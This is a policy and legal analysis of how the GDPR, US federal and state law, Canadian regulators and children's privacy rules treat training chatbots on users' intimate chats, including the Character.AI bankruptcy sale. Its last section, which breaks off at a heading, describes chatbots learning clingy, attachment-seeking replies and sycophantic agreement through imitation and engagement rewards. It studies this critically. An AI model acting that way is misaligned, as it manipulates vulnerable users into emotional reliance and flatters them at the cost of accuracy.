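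Suppose a man in Lyon writes to ChatGPT, "I've been on sertraline for depression since the divorce, and I can't face Monday's presentation. Can you cut it to five slides?" Training a model on his message is a separate use from answering it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) bases training on the legitimate interests of OpenAI, third parties and "broader society", and lets users opt out. OpenAI asks European users for consent before using their past chats to personalize ads. The man must therefore agree before his divorce can influence the ads he sees, but OpenAI can train a model on it unless he opts out.

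The main guidance on legitimate interests in AI training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. A company must pass all three parts of the opinion's test.

The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. OpenAI easily meets this requirement, because the EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify.

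The training must also be necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and no less intrusive method would work. Regulators should pay particular attention to how much personal data the company uses. OpenAI would have to explain why it needs this man's message when it could use chats from people who had agreed, or messages written by clinicians. It could reply that volunteers and clinicians don't write messages that combine depression and slides the way his does.

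Finally, the company's interest must outweigh the user's. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is and whether people could reasonably expect this use. The second factor is a problem for chatbot companies, since most users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that companies could train on their data. The EDPB counts extra safeguards in a company's favour, such as an unconditional opt-out before the processing starts. The GDPR's ordinary right to object is weaker, because users must give reasons related to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

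A company could plausibly pass this test for a request about slides. But the sentence about sertraline is health data, and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. One of its exceptions covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which doesn't fit a private chat. Others cover medical care under professional secrecy, and research or public interests that have a basis in law, but a company improving a general chatbot would struggle to use them. That leaves explicit consent, and the man hasn't given it by leaving on a switch he may never have seen.

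The problem could extend well beyond his message. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling against Meta by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate sensitive from ordinary items at collection, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Read literally, the ruling would make it unlawful to train on almost any large collection of chats without explicit consent.

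Companies could answer that their filters make the text anonymous before training, so the GDPR no longer applies to it. This is hard to defend for a detailed story that friends would recognize. Companies could also argue that courts shouldn't apply Article 9 so strictly to a company that isn't looking for health data. Cologne's higher regional court was fairly sympathetic to such arguments in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, but the decision was preliminary and the posts were already public.

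OpenAI's European policy doesn't name an Article 9 exception for training on chats. The company may rely on one that it explains elsewhere, but the man in Lyon couldn't learn that from the policy. In its opinion, the EDPB reminds regulators of Article 9 but doesn't analyse how it applies to AI training, so the most intimate chats are covered by the least guidance.

### When a model is anonymous, and what happens if the training was unlawful

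A finished model may fall outside the GDPR even if a company trained it on personal data. The EDPB would treat a model as anonymous if there is only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or that an ordinary query could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They should decide case by case, because the EDPB does not accept that models trained on personal data are always anonymous.

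The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests that regulators look for the results of extraction and membership inference tests, and for the ratio of training data to parameters. Planting fictional confessions in the training data would produce this kind of evidence. A large model whose pre-training data included the man's message once might well qualify, but a therapy chatbot fine-tuned on data from a few thousand patients might not, as Furukawa and Oprea's experiment suggests. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so regulators could disagree about cases in between.

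If a company trained unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole training dataset or even the model. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. A regulator seems very unlikely to order the erasure of a model with hundreds of millions of users because a small share of its training chats was used unlawfully.

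Whether unlawful training affects the later use of a model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the unlawful training counts against the company when it tries to justify running the model. Another company that licenses the model must also check how the developer trained it, and can't ignore a regulator's or court's finding that the training was unlawful. But if the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation shouldn't affect its use. This protects the man from leaks much better than it protects his right to refuse, because a developer could train on his message unlawfully, pay a fine and keep the improved model, as long as the model can't reveal anything about him.

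### Telling users who receives their words

When companies collect people's data, they must also tell them who will receive it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*, clarified this duty, though the case did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters that it would. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions.

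The Court made three rulings that matter for chats. Opinions are so closely linked to the person who holds them that they count as information about that person, whatever a recipient does with them. Text with the names removed may not be personal data for a recipient who has no way to identify the author. But the duty to inform depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data, so the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

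The Court was applying a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) points out that the definition of personal data and the relevant duties are identical in the GDPR. Constantin relies on the ruling to argue that OpenAI had to tell users about Project Lily's reviewers. OpenAI's European policy lists many kinds of service providers that receive personal data, from hosting companies to payment processors, but doesn't mention contractors who read and rate chats. OpenAI's help pages do mention them, so a dispute would probably depend on whether a help page is prominent enough.

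### The Italian fine and the court that annulled it

The Garante, the Italian regulator that fined Replika's maker, came closest to punishing a company for how it trained a general chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned the service from processing Italians' data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) and a related analysis by the same group, the ban never led to a lasting fine, but within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check.

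In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). That violation accounted for €9 million of the fine, according to Constantin. The other findings included poor transparency, a failure to report the bug to the Garante and a lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

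A judge of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has that base. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognized its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, but the judge held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

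The judge didn't examine OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about its legal basis for training, so the ruling leaves open whether the training was lawful. An early commentary by the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but it was written before the court published its reasons. The fine also still appears in news coverage, and Constantin cited it in September 2026 without mentioning that the court had annulled it.

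*Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, casts doubt on whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a subsidiary there. If Ireland can't, no European regulator can. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek, which has no EU base and which a dozen European authorities are investigating. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could escape all the fines by opening an EU office a month before the first one. This gap is serious for a chatbot's launch period but matters less for training that continues today, which the Irish regulator can investigate.

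### A proposal to relax the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make clear that AI training can be a legitimate interest. The changes were still a proposal in late May 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. They can't take effect until the European Parliament and the EU's member states agree on a text.

The Commission also proposed a new Article 9 exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data despite a company's efforts to keep it out. The company would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing it. The exception would help a developer whose filter missed the word "sertraline". It would be much less useful to a developer that wanted to train a model on conversations about depression, because it covers data that a company has tried to exclude.

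### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA applies to most health care providers, to insurers, and to companies that handle patient data for them. If the man told his doctor about the sertraline, HIPAA would protect the doctor's notes, but it wouldn't protect the same sentence in his personal ChatGPT account, because OpenAI isn't treating him or working for anyone who is. Nor would it protect a copy of his hospital record that he uploaded there himself. HIPAA does apply to a hospital's own chatbot account, because the chatbot company is then handling patient data for the hospital.

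That leaves the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. California gives people the right to tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information, such as health data, to what it needs to provide the service and a few other permitted purposes. But people have to ask, and the right covers only information the company uses to try to infer characteristics about a person. A developer would argue that it uses messages like this man's to teach its model how to answer them, not to work out whether he is depressed. If that argument succeeds, the right adds little to the training switch he already has.

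Two other Californian rules may be more useful. A company needs consent to use personal data in a way people wouldn't reasonably expect, unless it has disclosed a purpose that fits the context. And since 2025, the state's privacy law has recognized that an AI system can contain personal information if the system is capable of outputting that information. Someone who could show that a model repeats their story might therefore ask the company to delete the story from the model as well as from their chat history.

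Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, is the strictest of these laws. A company may collect health data only with consent for a specific purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. The act's definition of "collect" includes processing data in any manner, which seems to cover training. Training on the man's diagnosis isn't necessary to shorten a presentation, so if he lived in Seattle, the company would probably need his consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent under the act, and neither does agreeing because of a deceptive design. Individuals can also sue over violations.

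OpenAI acknowledges in its Health Privacy Notice that some of what people provide through its Health feature may be "Consumer Health Data" under the Washington act and a similar law in Nevada. The notice covers only that feature, but the act's definition depends on what the data reveals about a person's health, wherever they typed it. OpenAI's best defence would be that it removes identifying details before training, and that the act doesn't cover de-identified data. A court would then have to decide whether text that still describes a person's experiences can reasonably be linked to that person.

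The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. This lets it hold companies to what they have told people, but doesn't give users a general right to refuse training. In February 2024 it warned that a company could break the law by loosening its data practices, such as by using people's data for AI training, and announcing this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy.

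Anthropic's 2025 change is fairly safe from that charge, because the company showed every user a prompt and applied the change to old chats only if users resumed them. OpenAI looks more exposed because it dropped its promise about health conversations in November 2026. If it applied the new rule to earlier conversations without clearly telling users, it would be close to what the FTC warned about. Users can also sue over misleading statements, as two people have done over Project Lily.

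### Deleting the model

The FTC can go beyond a fine and require a company to delete models built with improperly used data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app that, according to the FTC, misled users about when it applied face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC had imposed a similar order on Cambridge Analytica in 2019, over data taken from Facebook users.

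Requiring a company to delete the model works well because it removes the benefit of the violation, whereas a company that expects a fine can treat it as the price of good training data. Deleting the model also undoes the training, which deleting a chat can't do.

Those models were much narrower than a general chatbot. Ordering OpenAI to delete a leading model would disrupt hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and a court might well find that excessive. If the company had used the chats only in post-training, an agency could instead order it to repeat that stage without them. This could also help European regulators, whose orders must be proportionate.

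### Canada's findings on chat data

The most direct official decision on training with users' chats is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal privacy commissioner published it in May 2026 with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. OpenAI argued that people had agreed to training by choosing to type personal information after seeing a notice. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators rejected this and found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats included sensitive information and users couldn't reasonably have expected their chats to be used for training.

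OpenAI's notice told ChatGPT users not to share sensitive information and warned that their chats might be reviewed and used for training. The investigators' tests showed that it appeared only once, when someone created an account. People without an account saw it only after ChatGPT had replied to their first message. OpenAI had also filtered out certain identifiers and told reviewers to exclude chats with personal information. The regulators accepted that these steps helped, but the filter left in people's opinions and characteristics, which could reveal their health or sexual orientation.

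OpenAI told the regulators that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The regulators thought that many users hadn't known about the training and so had no reason to look for an opt-out, though a company could present the low number as evidence that people don't mind. Until April 2024, users who opted out also had to give up their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design. Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting still controlled both training and chat history in February 2026, so the same criticism could apply to Google.

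The investigation's practical effect on chats is smaller than its reasoning suggests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists OpenAI's commitments, which include showing the notice to people without an account before their first message, but not asking users for express consent. OpenAI has retired both models involved, and people now know more about AI than they did in 2022, so the company could argue that users of its current models expect their chats to be used for training. That argument is weaker for intimate chats, because the regulators treated sensitivity as a separate reason to require express consent.

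### One message under five sets of rules

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the man's message about sertraline if he lives in the place named, uses a personal account and has never changed the training setting.

| Rules | Can the company train on his message? | What he can do | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Probably not without explicit consent | Object, ask for deletion, or complain to a regulator | How strictly courts will apply Article 9 to chats, and whether filtered text is still personal data |
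| US federal law | Usually yes, if the company doesn't mislead him; HIPAA doesn't apply | Complain to the FTC | Whether a notice on a help page is enough to avoid deceiving users |
| California | Probably yes | Opt out, ask for deletion, or ask the company to limit its use of sensitive data | Whether training is an unexpected use that requires consent |
| Washington State | Probably not without specific consent | Refuse or withdraw consent, ask for deletion, or sue | Whether removing names and similar details takes the message outside the act |
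| Canada: federal, British Columbia and Alberta | Not without express consent, on the reasoning about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Opt out or complain to a regulator | Whether the regulators would reach the same result for current models |

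## What changes when the user is a child?

In the United States, a company generally needs a parent's permission to collect what a child under 13 tells a chatbot. That federal protection ends at 13, and teenagers depend on state laws and company policies. European law gives some extra protection to everyone under 18. But nearly all of these rules apply only if the company knows the user's age, so a teenager who enters a false birth date usually gets the training settings for adults.

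### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* is based on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had turned to them for emotional support or advice. Twelve percent of all Americans that age would be about 2.5 million people. Only about half of parents said that their teenager used chatbots, so some parents can't be using parental controls because they don't know their teenager uses a chatbot.

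The Congressional Research Service cites another 2025 survey, in which 12% of teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The Washington Times (2025) reported figures from Aura, which makes a parental monitoring app. Among 10,000 users aged 13 to 17, 36.4% used AI companions mainly for sexual or romantic role-play, and 11.1% mainly for emotional or mental health support.

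Aura apparently assigned each teenager to only one of its six categories, since the percentages add up to exactly 100%. A teenager who flirted with a chatbot and also told it about panic attacks would appear in only one of them. The teenagers' parents had also installed a monitoring app, so the group may not be typical. Still, role-play can reveal as much as a confession. A 14-year-old who has told nobody that he is gay may reveal it through the characters he chooses.

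### What US law requires for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, applies to companies whose online services are directed to children under 13, and to other online companies that actually know they are collecting personal information from a child that young. These companies must get verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose the information. "Verifiable" means the company must take reasonable steps to check that the person agreeing is the parent, for instance by asking for a payment card. Parents can later have the information deleted and stop the company from collecting more.

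The maker of an AI toy for six-year-olds needs consent for every child who uses it, but a company with a general chatbot needs consent only for users it knows are under 13, so it has little reason to check users' ages.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of its updated requirements. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC wrote that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral.

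Suppose a homework app stores a ten-year-old's chats, including one about being afraid of her stepfather. Before the app's owner sends those chats to another company to train a model, it must ask a parent for permission to do that specifically. If the parent refuses, the child must still be able to use the app.

The requirement for separate consent doesn't cover a company that trains its own model. That company still needs a parent's consent to use the chats, but it can apparently ask in a single request for permission to answer the child and to train on the child's words. When an advertising industry group asked about product improvement, the FTC replied that companies may collect children's information for that purpose. They must tell parents the purpose, why they need to keep the information and when they will delete it. The large chatbot companies mostly train their own models, so the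 new requirement doesn't cover the most common case.

The amended rule is stricter about storage. Companies can't keep children's information indefinitely, and they must publish a policy with a timeframe for deleting it. But the rule doesn't set a maximum length for that timeframe.

### The Alexa and Kurbo cases

Two earlier COPPA cases involved products that companies had improved using children's data. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, and keeping written transcripts even after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to recognize children's speech.

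Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million. It also had to delete inactive child accounts and some recordings, and it could no longer build or improve its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The settlement didn't require Amazon to delete the speech models it had already trained.

A year earlier, the FTC had gone further against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Its app Kurbo helped children as young as eight track their weight and what they ate. According to the FTC, hundreds of users signed up as teenagers and later changed their profiles to show they were under 13, but the company let them continue without a parent's consent. WW paid $1.5 million. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the settlement also made WW destroy any models or algorithms built with the data of children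 under 13.

Amazon paid more than 16 times as much but kept its improved product. Kurbo's penalty would be far more serious for a large chatbot company. The case is also a warning against ignoring what users reveal after they sign up. If someone whose account gives an age of 20 types "I'm in sixth grade" and no employee reads the message, it is unclear whether the company "actually knows" the user's age.

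### The gap from 13 to 17

COPPA doesn't protect teenagers, and no other federal law fills that gap for chatbots. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot companies from training on minors' personal data, but it was still a bill when the Congressional Research Service described it in August 2026. The GUARD Act, also still a bill then, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would keep minors away from AI companions.

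California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the best-known state law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal statements. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. The law doesn't restrict training, so a company could refer a suicidal 15-year-old to a crisis line, as the law requires, and then train on the conversation.

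California's privacy act prohibits companies from selling the personal information of people under 16, or sharing it for targeted advertising across different services, without opt-in consent. Users aged 13 to 15 can give this consent themselves, and parents decide for younger children. But a company that trains its own model on a teenager's chats normally isn't selling them or sharing them for advertising, so the rule probably doesn't apply. Utah's law on mental health chatbots has a similar gap. It prohibits companies from selling or sharing what users type, but not from training their own models on it.

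New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, comes closest to solving the problem. A company that knows a user is between 13 and 17 may use their data only with the teenager's informed consent or where strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as providing the service the teenager asked for. Those purposes don't include research and development, so training a new model would probably need consent. The company has to ask for consent separately and make refusal the most prominent option, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic's 2025 pop-up for adults did.

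*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. That worry is reasonable for laws that regulate what a chatbot may write, but it is less of a problem for laws on training, because a company could follow the strictest state's rule for every teenager in the country without changing how its chatbot answers them.

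Regulators still know little about how much companies train on teenagers' chats. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children. According to its announcement, the FTC also asked how they use or share personal information from conversations. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that the orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a particular enforcement case. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a separate, wider investigation.

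### Age rules in Europe

Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, and countries may lower this to as low as 13. Germany has kept 16, while Italy chose 14. Younger children need a parent's consent or approval.

This age limit matters only when a company relies on consent. OpenAI bases training on its legitimate interests, so the limit doesn't directly apply to a 15-year-old in Berlin who asks ChatGPT about algebra. However, the GDPR gives particular weight to a child's interests when they conflict with a company's. If the 15-year-old writes about her depression, OpenAI probably needs explicit consent to train on the message, which in Germany would have to involve her parents.

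The UK's Children's Code covers any online service that people under 18 are likely to use, even if it isn't aimed at them. Companies should give children high privacy settings by default and leave optional uses of their data off until the child turns them on. Training looks like an optional use, because a company can answer a message without training on it. Courts and the privacy regulator must take the code into account, though it isn't itself a law. Under the code, companies should also either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks, or give every user a child's protections. Unlike COPPA, the code therefore gives companies a reason to find out how old their users are.

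### What the companies do with teenagers' chats

Rules for teenagers vary more between companies than rules for adults do. The table gives the date of each company's information because some may have changed their rules since then.

| Chatbot and date | Who can use it under 18 | Training on their chats | Training if the account gives an adult's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Teenagers from 13, with a parent's permission | Allowed unless the teenager or a linked parent turns it off | On by default |
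| Claude, 2025 | Nobody | No separate rule, because minors can't have accounts | On unless the user turns it off when asked |
| Gemini, 2025 | Teenagers, and younger children through accounts that parents manage | Off unless a teenager turns on "Keep Activity"; Google said it would not train on younger children's chats | On by default |
| Copilot, May 2025 | Teenagers | None for signed-in users under 18 | On by default |
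| Meta AI, March 2026 | Teenagers | No stated exclusion | On by default |
| Character.AI, December 2026 | Teenagers, but without open-ended chats | Unclear for chats from before the 2025 ban | Allowed |

Microsoft's exclusion is the strongest protection, because it works even if neither the teenager nor a parent opens the settings. Google's default also protects teenagers who do nothing. OpenAI's parental controls, launched in September 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's and turn off training without seeing any chats. But the controls help only if the parent knows about the teenager's account and the teenager accepts the link.

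Meta promises not to train on public data from the accounts of people under 18 in the EU, but it doesn't make the same promise about their conversations with Meta AI. For example, the promise covers a 16-year-old's public holiday photo and leaves out her private question to the chatbot about a pregnancy test.

### Minors' chats and the sale of Character.AI

Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it had collected many of their chats. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including chats from more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors.

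The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The chats covered self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company stored them with users' IP addresses and the risk scores it had given some users, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the terms proposed in November didn't restrict what the buyer could do with this data.

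On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

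The promise is an improvement, but it leaves large gaps. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably count as one, so the buyer would get her chats. The buyer might also get the chats of a 19-year-old who confided in a character at 16, because the promise seems to depend on the user's current age. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors.

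The buyer will also get Character.AI's models. The company acknowledges that it trains models on users' interactions. Kentucky alleges that these interactions included minors' emotional disclosures, in a lawsuit that Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot harm case by a state. If so, the buyer will own models trained on those children's messages, even though it won't receive the messages themselves. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the Kurbo case.

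Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone works out how Character.AI built its models. Delay could reduce what creditors receive, because users may leave. But the company has told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Checking those records before the sale seems reasonable, because a court could hardly take back a model once the buyer had copied or modified it.

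### A 15-year-old who says she is 19

Suppose a 15-year-old in Ohio opens a chatbot account with a birth date that makes her 19. Later she writes that she has been hurting herself since the start of term, mostly when her parents fight, and that nobody knows.

COPPA doesn't apply because she is over 12. If she were 12, it still might not apply to a general chatbot, because the company wouldn't know her age. For the same reason, New York's law wouldn't help her even if she lived there. Her parents can't turn off training through a linked account because they don't know she has an account. A well-designed chatbot would respond with care and suggest a crisis line whatever her age, but the company could then handle her message like an adult's, and train on it if she hasn't changed the default setting.

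A teenager who gives a false birth date to pass as an adult loses the most protection at the companies with the best rules for teenagers. If she had given her real age, Microsoft would have excluded her chats from training, and Google would have left training off until she turned it on. She loses less at OpenAI, which could have trained on her chats anyway unless she or a linked parent had objected. Anthropic would not have let her use its chatbot at all. She may have lied only to get an account, and a company shouldn't treat that as consent to train on her messages.

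### What age estimation would fix

In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor. The estimate is based on signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and what times of day the person is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra protections, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or identity document. The protections OpenAI announced limit content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play, but they don't exclude minors' conversations from training. The girl's message could therefore remain available for training even if the software correctly identified her as a minor.

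Adding that exclusion would be fairly easy. Suppose 100 million accounts list an adult's age, but 4 million of them belong to minors. Software that catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would find 3.2 million minors, miss 800,000 and flag 4.8 million adults.

If being flagged also takes away features that adults want, millions of them may have to send in a selfie or a passport to prove their age. But if the company only stops training on their chats, nobody has to prove anything. The company would lose training data from 8% of these accounts, which would matter little to it. It could even set the software to flag more accounts, so that it missed fewer minors.

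Age estimation still creates new data, because the company has to analyse how people behave and may then store a guess that a particular user is 15. Such guesses can be poor. Zaman and Garimella found that a model was poor at inferring ChatGPT users' age brackets from their messages. A company should therefore delete the behavioural signals once it has made the estimate, and should not use the estimate for advertising.

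Selfies also raise a legal problem, because COPPA treats a photo of a child under 13 as personal information. In 2025 the FTC declined to let companies collect photos for age estimation without a parent's consent. But in February 2026 it said it would limit enforcement when companies collect children's data to verify age, as long as they follow the rest of the rule, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*. The policy doesn't bind state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA.

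A phone could provide the age instead. Under a California law due to take effect in January 2027, whoever sets up a device for a child enters the child's age, and apps can then receive an age range. The law treats a company that receives the range as knowing it, so the company could no longer rely on a false birth date entered in its own sign-up form. This method needs no photo or identity document, but it fails if the teenager set up the phone herself.

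### Secrets that a teenager keeps from a parent

Knowing the age of the ten-year-old in the earlier example wouldn't settle who should decide whether her conversations can be used for training. COPPA gives that decision to parents, which makes sense for a seven-year-old who can't understand what a model is. It makes less sense when the child has disclosed something about a parent, or something she is hiding from one. The ten-year-old wrote that she was afraid of her stepfather, and he or her mother might be the one who answers the request for consent.

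A parent's refusal works well even if the parent doesn't know what the child wrote. If the Ohio girl's mother turned off training for a linked account because she dislikes technology companies, she would protect her daughter's secret without learning it. Her permission would be worth much less, because she might give it thinking her daughter asks about algebra, and so let a company use something her daughter would never have let anyone read.

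The company can't fix this by giving the mother more information. A request to train on "a conversation about self-harm on 12 November" would be specific enough for informed consent but would also expose the secret. There may be good reasons to tell a parent that a child is in danger. OpenAI can alert linked parents to signs of acute distress, although Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a small test in which two of four linked parents received no warning. But wanting training data doesn't give a company a good reason to reveal a child's secret.

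Some laws already make exceptions to parental consent for counselling. California lets children aged 12 and over agree to some counselling themselves if they are mature enough. The GDPR's introductory text says parental consent shouldn't be necessary for counselling services offered directly to a child. These exceptions help a child get support that a parent might block. They don't show that the child should also decide alone whether a company may train on what she said, because she can get the support without the training.

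The better rule is probably to leave minors' intimate chats out of training by default, and to let neither a parent nor a child override this alone. A company could ask users for permission once they turn 18, when they can better judge what they wrote at 15. But it would then have to store a teenager's most painful conversations for years in case they agree. It would be safer to delete the chats on the usual schedule and invite young adults to contribute new accounts of what they went through.

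Leaving these chats out makes it harder for a company to train a system to detect risk, because real messages are difficult to replace. If messages written by clinicians and young adult volunteers proved insufficient, the strongest case for an exception would be for training a separate classifier that detects danger, with independent oversight and a ban on using the chats for anything else.

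## Does training on intimate conversations make chatbots seek attachment?

Training on intimate conversations can make chatbots seek attachment, but what the company rewards probably matters more than how intimate the conversations are. A company that rewards replies for pleasing users or keeping them talking may end up with a clingy chatbot even if it never trains on intimate conversations. If it does train on them but has trained raters judge the replies by stricter rules, the chatbot may encourage people to rely on it less. Researchers have tested several kinds of reward, but none of the experiments described here isolates the effect of intimate content.

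A chatbot's behaviour is attachment-seeking if it encourages emotional reliance, for instance by claiming to miss the user or discouraging them from leaving. The term describes what the chatbot writes and doesn't imply that it wants anything. If the woman who relapsed said she was going to bed, an ordinary reply would wish her good night. An attachment-seeking reply might be "Already? I thought I was the one you could talk to."

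### Four routes from chats to clinginess

| Route | What the company does | How attachment-seeking could result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Trains the model to write replies taken from emotional conversations | Some of those replies are clingy, and the model learns to write more like them |
| Ratings | Rewards replies similar to ones users liked | Users may like hearing that they are right or that they matter |
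| Engagement rewards | Rewards replies after which users kept chatting or came back | A user who feels guilty or curious may stay longer |
| Choice of version | Tests several versions and releases the one people use most | Some users may find the winning version hard to leave |

Leaving intimate chats out of training would be most effective against imitation. It would have less effect on what the chatbot learns from ratings, because a reward model can learn from chats about spreadsheets that people like agreement, then score agreement highly when someone describes a marriage. It might have no effect on which version a company chooses, because the company can count how often people return without training on anything they wrote. Someone who has opted out of training would probably still be counted.

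### Copying emotional dialogue

Clingy replies can pass from one version of a chatbot to the next. A user might write "I can't sleep without talking to you", and the chatbot might answer "I can't either". If the company uses that answer as a good example when training the next version, that version learns to answer that way. Users then have more conversations like this, which the company may use to train the version after that.

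A model can also learn emotional language without private chats, because fiction is full of characters who beg each other to stay. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai, a companion app, got bland replies when it trained its chatbot on standard collections of dialogue. When the company used novels and other literature instead, the replies became more captivating.

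Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested imitation more carefully in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and told a model to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies. On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question came with a statement of sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree when a user stated a false belief.

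The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The users' words were identical in the warm and cold versions, so the replies must have caused the difference.

This experiment provides little evidence about intimate chats in particular, because Ibrahim and colleagues used a broad mix of conversations and filtered out sexual and similar content. They suggest that the emotional dialogues behind real companion apps could have a stronger effect. They also measured errors and agreement, not whether the chatbot sought attachment, and a chatbot can agree with a sad person's false belief without asking them to stay.

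### How a small preference grows

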